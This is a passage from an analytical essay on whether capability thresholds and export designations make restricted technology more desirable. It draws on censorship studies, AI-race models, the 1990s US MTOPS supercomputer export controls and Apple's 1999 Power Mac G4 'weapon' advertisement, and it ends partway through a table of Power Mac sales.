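# Do Regulatory Capability Thresholds Make a Restricted Technology More Desirable? Supercomputers, Cryptography, Dual-Use Lists and Frontier AI

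## How a capability threshold could attract what it restricts

A capability threshold is a measured level of performance above which a legal restriction or duty applies. Governments have set thresholds in operations per second for computers, key length for encryption software and, more recently, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. A designation is an official act that places a product, model, organism or company in a restricted or specially regulated class. It need not be based on a number, since officials also list pathogens and foreign firms by name.

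Governments adopt these measures to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, or at least to know who has them. But the measures are usually public. A buyer, an investor or a foreign ministry that learns of a restriction on a machine also learns something about the machine, and may want it more as a result. Apple used that inference in a 1999 advertisement, and there is concern that the June 2026 export order on two models from the AI company Anthropic could have the same effect. It is hard to establish whether restrictions attract people to what they restrict, because a restriction changes supply and beliefs at the same time.

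### Who draws the line, and what follows from crossing it

Legislatures write some thresholds into statutes, but more often they leave the number to an agency, which can revise it. Allied states sometimes agree on a common figure. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), written just after the Cold War ended, describes an early case, the US export rules for supercomputers. Machines rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second or more were subject to a safeguards plan, which required the operator to keep restricted nationals away from the machine, control passwords strictly, limit which programs could run, and keep the machine off all networks.

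Crossing a threshold can have different legal consequences. A ban forbids a sale, transfer or use. A licence requirement permits it case by case, so the agency has a record of who applied and whom it refused. A notification duty allows the activity as long as the person responsible informs the government, and the public may never hear of it if the filing stays confidential. A published list names items or companies and usually attaches some other obligation to them.

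These forms differ in how much they restrict supply and how much they reveal. A confidential notification doesn't restrict supply and informs almost nobody. A public list with light duties mostly reveals information and barely restricts supply. A well-publicised ban does a lot of both, so the two effects are hardest to separate there, even though most of the anecdotes come from such bans.

### The signal effect, with numbers

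The signal effect is a change in demand, investment or rivalry that occurs when people infer something about a product's capability from its designation. For this to happen, officials must have measured something that buyers have not. Buyers must then hear of the designation and raise their estimate of the product. They must also still be able to act on that estimate by buying the product, investing in its maker or copying it.

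Suppose a buyer believes that 20 of 100 machines are top-class but can't tell which, so each machine has a 20% chance of being top-class. A well-placed threshold labels 90% of the top-class machines and 10% of the rest, which makes 18 top-class machines and 8 others. The chance that a labelled machine is top-class rises from 20% to 18 in 26, or about 69%, while the chance for an unlabelled machine falls to 2 in 74, or under 3%.

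If the threshold goes out of date as ordinary machines improve, and 60% of them now exceed it, the label applies to the same 18 top machines and to 48 others. A labelled machine then has an 18 in 66 chance, about 27%, of being a top machine, so the buyer learns very little from the label. This is a realistic worry for computing, where Goodman and colleagues warned that technical progress threatened to make parts of the rules "obsolete before they are published".

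The buyer's prior belief about a product's quality matters as much as the threshold. Someone who has read the benchmarks and already gives a machine a 90% chance of being top-class would raise that estimate only to about 99% on seeing the accurate label. So the signal effect should be strongest for obscure products whose quality is hard to judge, and weak for famous ones that anyone can test.

A higher opinion of the product does not guarantee a sale, either. Buyers can also expect the same label to bring paperwork and inspections, and spare parts or updates may one day stop. Some will therefore buy a different machine even if they think the restricted one is excellent.

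### Denial, attention and avoidance

The denial effect comes from losing access. A buyer who can no longer get the restricted product is left with a foreign equivalent, a larger number of weaker units, or a home-made version. The refusal makes each of these more attractive without changing anyone's view of how good the original was. A government that had considered a domestic industry too expensive may now fund one.

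Soviet supercomputing illustrates the effect but also shows why it is hard to attribute to Western controls. Goodman and colleagues wrote that security policies in both the Soviet Union and the West forced the Soviet industry to develop largely on its own. Western controls were therefore only part of the cause. The case also shows that denial can prompt effort without producing a competitive industry. Soviet designers put much ingenuity into parallel machines and algorithms, but Soviet and Russian factories could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors when Western chips held over a million.

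The attention effect occurs when a designation leads people to consider something dangerous that they had not been considering, unlike the buyer in the worked example, who already had the machine in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called the underlying idea an attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data increases risk, even though the information is already public. He argues that there are countless ways to do harm and an adversary has to work out which are worth pursuing, so a defender who publishes a careful ranking of the worst vulnerabilities does part of the adversary's work.

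Bostrom added that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers them may infer that the idea is valuable. This second mechanism is closer to the signal effect. He catalogued possible harms without estimating how common or serious they are, so his paper supports only the claim that attention effects can happen.

Avoidance has the opposite effect. A producer who dislikes the burden above the threshold designs, trains or reports a product so that it stays below, and fewer people then hold the restricted capability, at least on paper. Avoidance also makes the label less informative. If half of the makers whose top machines would have crossed the well-placed threshold keep them just under it, only 9 top machines carry the label, alongside the 8 ordinary ones. The chance that a labelled machine is a top machine drops from 69% to 53%, while the chance for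 an unlabelled machine rises from under 3% to 13%. Buyers who understand this will start to look just below the threshold.

### The test for each case

All four effects leave traces, but other causes leave similar ones.

| Effect | Sales | Investment | Rivals' programmes | Other causes of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Rise among buyers who kept full access, mainly for little-known products | Flows to the designated firm and to makers of similar products | Rivals fund the same capability and cite the designation | Launch publicity; the product's own merits; stockpiling before an expected ban |
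| Denial | Fall for the restricted product among barred buyers; rise for substitutes | Flows to domestic or third-country suppliers | Replacement projects begin after a refusal, in barred countries only | Older industrial plans; cheaper components; the rival's own import rules |
| Attention | First enquiries from people with no earlier interest | New projects on listed items but not on equally dangerous unlisted ones | Work begins with no trace in earlier plans | A discovery or attack that alerted regulators and rivals alike |
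| Avoidance | Products crowd just below the threshold | Developers pay for designs that economise on the measured quantity | Rivals combine many sub-threshold units | Ordinary price tiers; technical limits at the same level |

A rise in demand after a designation is weak evidence that the designation caused it, because officials tend to restrict new and unusually powerful products that would have sold well anyway. The most useful comparison is between people who knew of the designation and kept their access and those who knew of it and lost theirs. If demand rises among people who kept their access, losing access cannot be the reason. It also helps to compare the product with a similar one just under the threshold, to check whether the trend began before the designation, and to ask whether buyers could already have learned the same thing from a benchmark or a product launch. Letters, budgets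 and minutes in which decision-makers cite the designation as a reason are stronger evidence than timing alone.

### What happens when people ban books and label games

Governments do not assign export controls at random, so the best measurements come from consumer goods. Stories of censorship backfiring go back at least to 1877, when *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, a brief notice, put one book's sales in England at 500 copies before its prosecution and 125,000 after. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Neither story compares the book with a similar one that was not censored, and prosecuted books that sold poorly are rarely written about.

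*Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) used monthly loan data from a large library supplier, covering 38 US states from January 2021 to June 2022. Loans of the 25 most-banned books rose by 12% in the six months after each title's first ban, relative to 349 control titles with similar earlier circulation. Individual school districts and public libraries imposed the bans, so the study could also measure loans in places where the books remained available. Loans rose by 11.2% even in states with no bans, an increase that denial of access cannot explain.

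The gain was also concentrated among authors with few earlier books, which fits the signal account. Loans of their titles rose by about 25%, while loans of titles by more prolific authors did not change. Still, a loan does not prove that the reader thought more highly of the book. Some people presumably borrowed these titles as a protest, a motive with no obvious counterpart in the market for supercomputers.

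The same paper's null result deserves equal weight. Loans of the other 443 banned books rose by 1.1% with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero and far from 12%. Most of the banned books had appeared only in mass bans of eight or more titles, and the less-banned titles drew much less press and social-media coverage than the top 25. *Book bans in political context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It studied 2,532 bans from the 2021–22 school year and found little effect on state or national interest in the targeted books as measured by Google searches, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*. The obscurity of most bans probably explains the difference, because the average effect across thousands of them can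 be near zero even if a few notorious bans increase sales.

Bans also bring less notoriety as they become common. PEN America, a free-expression group that tracks book bans, describes two authors who were delighted when *The New York Times* called about a ban on their picture book in 2017. By 2026, after nearly 23,000 recorded bans in five years, a single ban was rarely newsworthy.

There is less research on warning labels. In a 2009 experiment, Elly Konijn of VU University Amsterdam and her colleagues gave 310 Dutch children and adolescents short descriptions of video games with age or violence labels and asked how much they wanted to play each one. Fox News reported at the time that the stricter the age label, the more attractive they found the game. Violence labels had a stronger appeal for those who habitually resisted rules. Because the experimenters controlled the labels, the evidence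 that the labels affected the games' appeal is fairly strong. However, the experiment measured only how much participants said they wanted to play, without requiring them to spend money or take any risk.

Sudden legal threats produce the sharpest jumps in interest, though for a different reason. *Trends in Abortion- and Contraception-Related Internet Searches* covers the weeks after the leak of the US Supreme Court's draft ruling against abortion rights in 2022. Even in Republican-leaning states without a ban ready to take effect, abortion searches rose from about 15,800 to 73,600 per 10 million in a week, an increase 44% greater than in comparable Democratic-leaning states. After the final ruling, the difference reached 68%. People there seem to have been responding to the prospect of losing access to something they might need. A surge of orders just before an export rule takes effect could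 have the same cause, so it would not by itself show that the rule had made the product more attractive.

Some evidence suggests that restriction can instead reduce interest. *Association Between State Indoor Tanning Legislation and Google Search Trends Data*, which covers 2006 to 2019, reports that searches for indoor tanning fell faster in states that banned it for all minors than in states with looser laws. The bans may have reduced interest, or declining interest may have made the bans easier to pass.

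Together, the studies support a modest signal effect when a ban is rare and widely reported, and the banned thing was little known. They do not show that bans in general attract people to what is banned. All of them concern individual consumers. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also caution that their result does not extend to a nationwide ban.

### When the audience is a rival

A competitor may also use a designation to estimate how far ahead somebody is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which such knowledge is dangerous. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety always wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster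 affecting everyone. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

The danger of teams knowing each other's capabilities is easiest to see when every capability is public. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so if the leader is any safer than that, the runner-up gains by undercutting it. A leader with a narrow lead must therefore take large risks to stay ahead. When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, they cannot react to a close race, and all choose *s* = µ/(*en*),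 or full safety if that exceeds 1.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero when neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the probabilities are 50%, 78% and 67%, so making all capabilities public is safer than each team knowing only its own. Total ignorance remains safest throughout, but few real developers are ignorant of their own capabilities.

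The model fixes the number of teams and their capabilities, so no team can respond to news by investing more. It shows that information can lower safety in a race already under way, but it does not cover whether a designation would start one. The arithmetic suggests why that would matter. With no information, full enmity and µ = 1, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

Its result also depends heavily on the assumption that the best score wins for certain. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest between two states in which a lead only improves the odds. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are close cut safety, while states that discover they are far apart take more care. The second effect is larger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, except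 where small leads nearly settle the race. To illustrate the danger of ignorance, the paper cites Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

Other models also give some reason to keep rivals informed. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a deployment lag. A designation before a model's release would shorten that lag. In these models, an accurate public label could calm a race, depending on what it revealed about the gap between rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader does not deploy a risky technology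 unless it catches up.

There is little direct evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move worth one step and an unsafe move worth one and a half. Each unsafe move added to the player's private risk of a setback. The preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not change how often people chose the unsafe move, and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind was also associated with more unsafe play, but less reliably. In the fullest version of the analysis, this association was statistically significant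 only after accounting for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). The players could also see exactly where they stood after every round, whereas a rival state or company that reads a designation learns only that someone has crossed a line that may be years out of date.

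## The MTOPS limits on supercomputer exports, 1991 to 2006

For about fifteen years, the United States used a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to decide whether it was too powerful to export freely. The controls predated this measure. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that the early arrangement relied on informal guidelines and worked well enough because supercomputers were large, few and hard to run without the maker's help. By the late 1980s, much smaller machines could match their performance. American makers complained that European and Japanese rivals were taking markets closed to American firms, and lobbied for a precise definition of a supercomputer.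 A 1988 trade law provided one, and MTOPS replaced the older speed measures in the early 1990s.

### Turning a chip into a number

Exporters calculated the rating, formally called composite theoretical performance (CTP), from a machine's specifications, without running a program on it. The official technical note, as it appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), gives three steps.

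1. Find the rate R of each computing element, roughly each circuit that can do arithmetic at the same time as the others. For floating-point arithmetic, the kind most scientific programs use, R is one divided by the time in microseconds that an addition or a multiplication takes, whichever is quicker. An element that completes one operation per clock cycle has an R equal to its clock rate in megahertz. If it completes two per cycle, R is double that.
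2. Multiply R by a word-length factor, L = 1/3 + W/96, where W is the number of bits in each number the element handles. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The result is the element's theoretical performance, TP.
3. Add up the elements, fastest first, counting the fastest in full and the others at a discount: CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ. If the elements share memory, each C is 0.75. If they don't, C starts at 0.75 and falls in stages to 0.30 beyond the 256th element, with a further cut for slow connections.

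A 550 MHz Pentium III Xeon, an Intel server chip on sale in 1999, can be treated as two elements, one completing two 32-bit additions per cycle and the other two 32-bit multiplications. Each element has a rate of 550 × 2 = 1,100, and multiplying by 2/3 gives 733.3. The chip's rating is 733.3 × (1 + 0.75), or 1,283 MTOPS. A server with eight of these chips has sixteen elements and a rating of 733.3 × (1 + 15 × 0.75), or 8,983 MTOPS. Both results match the manufacturer's figures in *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Two chips are rated at 2,383 MTOPS, so adding a second chip put an ordinary server over the 2,000 MTOPS line that mattered most in the late 1990s.

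The note left a large gap because it did not count computers joined only by a local network as one machine. The law treated them as separate, smaller computers, regardless of their combined performance.

In his May 1991 column *If you like pointless exercises*, the computer designer Gordon Bell attacked the formula before it took hold. He wrote that no machine could ever deliver its CTP because the figure "has no physical significance". In his view, it mixed arithmetic rates, logic rates and word lengths using more or less random constants. The previous measure had at least come close to manufacturers' advertised peak speeds, and anyone could check it by experiment. Bell wanted the government to use standard test programs such as Linpack, which times a computer solving equations.

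Bell was chief scientist of a computer company and opposed the controls, but he was right that the rating did not measure any work a machine actually does. It is less clear that this mattered, since a threshold only has to rank machines roughly in the right order. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that officials, industry representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that delivered performance varied by a factor of two relative to the rating. That is a large error, but in the late 1990s chips could improve by more than that in a year, so an out-of-date limit could do as much damage as a bad formula.

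The source of the inputs matters more for the signal effect. The technical note based the rating on execution times certified by the manufacturer, and it treated circuits as working simultaneously if the manufacturer claimed so in a manual or brochure. An engineer choosing a computer could therefore learn nothing from its MTOPS rating that the manufacturer had not already published. If the rating changed anyone's opinion of a machine, it was more likely someone who didn't read specifications.

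### From 195 to 190,000

The first MTOPS limit, 195, came from a revision of the agreement with Japan. By 1993 it covered workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, and the new Clinton administration announced that it would raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and would go no higher than 1,500, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service history by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006). The rule that took effect in February 1994 set the limit at 1,500 and stated that the United States was still seeking 2,000. By then the definition of a supercomputer depended partly on bargaining between the two governments.

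In January 1996 the administration sorted the world's countries into four tiers. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to tier 2, which included much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 held 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and exports there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy practically nothing. Exporters selling computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 had to judge whether the buyer was really civilian.

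Some exporters misjudged their buyers or didn't try to assess them. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) records that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. McLoughlin and Fergusson identify the site as Arzamas-16, where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The US government demanded the machines back, and after two years of talks Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In China, a Sun Microsystems computer sold by a Hong Kong distributor was found at a military research institute in Changsha and went back to the United States in November 1997.

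The same month, Congress responded with a notice rule in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3, and Commerce passed the notice to other agencies. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check every such machine after delivery.

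Later summaries differ on some of the increases that followed. The steps in the table up to August 2000 come from the 1994 rule and GAO's reports, except for the start date of the 195 MTOPS limit. That date and the last two steps come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| By 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
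| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | Licences for tier 3 |
| February 1998 | 2,000 | Advance notice of civilian sales to tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military | Licences for tier 3; the military limit and a 6,500 notice level were due in January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Licences for tier 3, with the notice level going to 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Licences for tier 3, with the notice level to follow in February 2001 |
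| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licences for tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licences for tier 3 |

The later limits closely matched the performance of products that companies were about to sell. Intel expected a 750 MHz version of the Xeon by July 2000, and estimated that a four-chip server would rate 6,250 MTOPS and an eight-chip server 12,251. The July 1999 limits were just above these estimates, at 6,500 and 12,300. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 was slightly above the 26,000 rating of an eight-chip server due in early 2001. The 190,000 limit reportedly allowed for a popular design with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips.

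In its July 1999 report to Congress, the administration conceded that computers at every level had military uses, but justified raising the limits on the ground that machines below the new ones were too common to control. A licence requirement therefore meant that a computer was not yet common, rather than that officials had found it especially dangerous. A buyer who understood this would have taken the requirement as a sign that the computer would soon be widely available.

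In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls but kept them because the 1998 act obliged him to. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the provisions that required them. The controls were still in force in December 2005, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among exporting states on arms and dual-use goods, replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. The United States adopted the new metric in 2006. The change met part of Bell's complaint by dropping short words and logic operations, but the new figure was still a calculated peak, not a measured speed.

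### What the reviews stopped

The best evidence on the notice rule is GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), which covers the rule's first thirteen months. Exporters filed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. Agencies let 828 sales go ahead without a licence, required licence applications for 101 and sent back nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 applications, Commerce approved 16, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, usually because the exporter had asked for the application back or missed a deadline to provide more information. A returned application blocked the sale unless the exporter tried again, which few did. The rule therefore stopped or at least delayed about 9% of proposed sales.

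The agencies objected for different reasons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections, 39 of them about China. In 29 of those, the buyer was in telecommunications, an industry the agency's officials considered close to the Chinese military. Another 21 objections, from several agencies, concerned India, mostly because of the sanctions that followed its nuclear tests in May 1998. State Department officials also objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies on human rights grounds.

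Checks after delivery had less effect. The Commerce Department had verified 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year. Of the 286 it had not verified, 187 were in China, which had refused such visits until June 1998. An inspector could confirm that a computer was in the right building, but not what calculations it was running. One unfinished check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

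Overall export volumes stayed high. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the United States approved 4,092 high-performance computers for tier 3 countries, nearly half of them for China. Only 141 counted as licensed sales to possibly sensitive users. Most civilian buyers therefore faced only a ten-day wait for a designated machine. The rules of the late 1990s were closer to a requirement to notify the government, which could block a sale, than to a ban. In principle, these were good conditions for a signal effect, since most buyers could still get the machines.

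### Whether control could still work

Two studies from Stanford University provided the arguments for raising the limits. The first, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), argued that computer controls make sense only if some important military problems require high-performance computing, countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features, such as size or dependence on the maker, that allow governments to keep track of them.

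The study turned this into a method for choosing a threshold. The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments cannot realistically control, given how many exist, how small they are, how many dealers sell them and how easily owners can upgrade them. The upper bound is the lowest performance above that level that an important military application needs. A useful threshold has to lie between the two, so none exists once the lower bound rises past the needs of all the applications worth protecting.

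In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. It expected this to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. Applications in military research and weapons design clustered from about 7,000 MTOPS, and those in military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, from about 10,000. The gap between the lower bound and these applications was therefore narrow and closing. The study also criticized governments for tending to put off reviewing the limits until industry pressure became intense, and recommended a review at least once a year.

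Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still judged the controls viable, but "much weaker than in the past". Although high-performance computers had many military uses, it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, was likely to interest a country of concern, and required a computer that governments could control.

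GAO was unconvinced by the first study. It said in a 1998 report that Goodman and colleagues had offered no data to show that machines at those levels were uncontrollable, and had not assessed what China or Russia could do with them, although the government had asked for that assessment. The study's principal author replied that the government didn't collect the necessary information. GAO also found little foreign competition. The only global rivals were three Japanese companies, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of testimony on the same findings, notes that American makers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3.

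Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, defended the notice rule at a hearing in October 1999, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). He said the process had "performed brilliantly" and listed sales it had blocked, including a $250,000 computer for the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, whose reactors produce plutonium, and a $348,000 computer for the Harbin Institute of Technology, which he said made rocket casings for China's missile programme. Industry had predicted in 1995 that 7,000 MTOPS machines would be widely available by 1997, but he pointed out that they still were not. He thought it virtually certain that at least 100 American computers would reach weapons sites if the notice level rose to 6,500 MTOPS.

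Milhollin was too confident in his figure of 100. It is close to the number of sales that went to licensing, and those included cases where the evidence was a Chinese telephone company's presumed connections, or where the exporter abandoned the paperwork. The six denials are stronger evidence, as are nine cases in which agencies objected to a buyer that had already received an American computer under the earlier system, when exporters did their own screening. Four of the nine were Indian buyers caught by the new sanctions, but the other five, four in China and one in Israel, suggest that officials knew things about customers that exporters did not.

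Milhollin counted suspicious buyers, whom a review can identify whether or not it keeps them from getting computing power elsewhere. Goodman and his Stanford co-authors instead asked how much power a determined country could obtain despite the controls, and on that question the evidence increasingly supported them. By May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee had reported clusters of ordinary computers reaching about 70,000 MTOPS, more than twice the limit the government would set in August 2000. GAO, which had doubted in 1998 and 1999 that such machines were beyond control, concluded in December 2000 that controlling individual machines was ineffective. But weapons scientists at Los Alamos told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, so the controls may still have slowed barred buyers and made more work for them.

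### Whether buyers or makers wanted the label

Buyers in the documented cases wanted computers for reasons that had nothing to do with their legal status. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Russia had applied for computers for nuclear-related purposes, and that Washington had refused several times, before the IBM machines reached Arzamas-16. Russia's demand therefore predated the refusals, which changed how it got the machines. A June 1998 Department of Energy study, summarised by GAO, explains such demand. Faster computers would help China's weapons designers most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests, because China had test data to put into its simulations, whereas a country starting from nothing could design a crude bomb on a personal computer.

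Sales figures give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Exports rose in every tier after the 1996 reform removed the licence requirement for most civilian sales between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. If the requirement had made these computers more attractive, removing it should have reduced their appeal. The former Pentagon official Stephen Bryen told the 1999 hearing that China had no American supercomputers before 1996 and more than 600 by the time of the hearing. Annual licence approvals fell from 395 to 42 with the reform, simply because fewer sales needed a licence. The comparison is rough because chips were improving so quickly that an ordinary server could come to count as a "high-performance computer", so exports could rise without buyers wanting more exotic machines. Still, it suggests that buyers cared less about any prestige the restriction conferred than about avoiding the paperwork.

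Buyers also did not favour the most restricted models. The computers approved for tier 3 averaged 3,568 MTOPS, about half the level at which civilian sales needed a licence, though price is probably the main reason. GAO found that when agencies objected to a sale, some exporters withdrew the application and shipped computers rated below 2,000 MTOPS instead. These substitutions are stronger evidence that restriction did not attract buyers, since a customer who accepts a less powerful computer to avoid a review presumably wants it for computing rather than for the distinction of owning something controlled.

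The best documented effect of the MTOPS limits is that manufacturers worked hard to avoid them. Johnston describes electronics and computer companies lobbying for higher limits during the 1992 presidential campaign and throughout 1993, and praising the White House when they got them. By 1999 the industry had a dedicated lobby, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Its co-chairman, Dan Hoydysh of the computer company Unisys, took a small two-processor board to the House hearing to show members what they were regulating, and insisted that "this is not a supercomputer". He said that companies had lost sales and had sometimes removed capability from their products to bring them below the threshold. He had an interest in making the rules look costly, but GAO's finding about smaller replacement orders supports his account.

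Milhollin, on the opposite side of the argument, also treated the restriction as bad for a company's brand. He told the committee that computer companies should be grateful for the reviews, which had saved them the embarrassment of supplying a missile factory in a sale worth no more than a few cars. Neither he nor Hoydysh suggested that a company might gain customers because its computers were restricted.

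Hoydysh told the committee that MTOPS ratings had become so inflated that nobody understood them, but "6,000 is sure a lot of them, so it scares people". He meant legislators, and he wanted a different measure for that reason. Apple had already advertised its own machine's export status to customers.

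## Apple's Power Mac G4 and Sony's PlayStation 2

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, its new line of professional desktop computers, at a publishing trade show in San Francisco on 31 August 1999. In its announcement, Apple (1999) promised "supercomputer-level performance" of more than a billion floating-point operations per second and said that programs such as the image editor Photoshop ran up to twice as fast as on PCs with Intel's 600 MHz Pentium III chip. According to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*, Steve Jobs, then interim chief executive, told the audience that the government classified the machine as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to over 50 nations.

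Jobs then previewed a television advertisement in which tanks surround the computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*, the narrator says that for the first time in history the US government has classified a personal computer as a weapon, and that the Pentagon wants to keep it out of the wrong hands. The narrator says of Pentium PCs, "well they're harmless". The crowd "thundered its approval", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple is back, long live Microsoft!* (1999).

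### What the export rules restricted

The 450 MHz model was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*. The rating rises in proportion to clock speed, so the 400 and 500 MHz models would have been rated at about 2,470 and 3,080. All three were above the 2,000 MTOPS line for tier 3 but far below the 12,300 MTOPS at which civilian buyers there needed a licence. The table shows how the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which took effect four weeks before the launch, applied to these models.

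| Buyer of a G4 | At launch | From 23 January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in tier 1 or 2, including Western Europe, Japan and Hong Kong | No licence or advance notice | No change |
| Civilian in tier 3 | Seller gives notice and waits ten days; licence only if an agency objects | No notice |
| Military in tier 3 | Licence | No licence, except for certain weapons-related buyers and uses |
| Anyone in tier 4, such as Iraq or Iran | Virtual embargo | No change |

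Jobs's "over 50 nations" roughly matches tiers 3 and 4 combined, but "prohibited" was true only of tier 4, where the embargo covered Pentium PCs too. For civilian buyers in tier 3, the notice requirement ended 145 days after the launch. On 1 July, two months before the launch, the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) had already announced the higher limits that would end it.

The G4 was not "classified as a weapon," because the State Department controlled weapons exports under a separate list. The G4 fell under the Commerce Department's rules for civilian goods with possible military uses because of a formula, and no official had judged this particular computer dangerous. The Pentagon also had a smaller role than the advertisement implied, since it was only one of the agencies that could object to a notice. Intel machines were not exempt either, and a server with two Pentium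 III Xeons needed the same notice. Apple could accurately have said that a single G4 chip crossed a threshold that took two Intel chips to cross.

The press made the restriction sound even stronger. PIworld, a printing-trade publication, reported Jobs as saying that the US military had ordered Apple not to ship the computer to certain countries. In October, Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that the G4 was missing from Apple's product launch in Hong Kong and blamed the US government. But Hong Kong was in tier 2, where sellers needed no licence for computers up to 20,000 MTOPS. Apple may have worried about machines ending up in mainland China, but a worldwide shortage of G4 chips is a more likely explanation. Although Apple was telling customers in its advertisements that the ban applied to the G4, the same article reported the company's position that it did not, because Apple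 did not intend the computer for military or weapons use.

### Power Mac sales before and after the advertisement

Buyers in the United States, Western Europe and Japan could buy a G4 as freely as any other computer, so losing access could not have caused any extra demand from them. Apple did not publish Power Mac sales by country, but its worldwide figures allow a rough check. The figures below come from Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2000) and, for the June 2000 quarter, Apple's *Q4'00 Summary Data*. The weekly rates account for an extra week in the December 1999 quarter.

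| Quarter | Power Macs sold | Per week | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 326,000 | 25,100 | Before the G4 |
| March 1999 | 401,000 | 30,800 | Before the G4 |
| September 1999 | 223,000 | 17,200 | G4 on sale for under four weeks; chip shortage |
| December 1999 | 355,000 | 25,400 | Restriction in force; slower models at the same prices |
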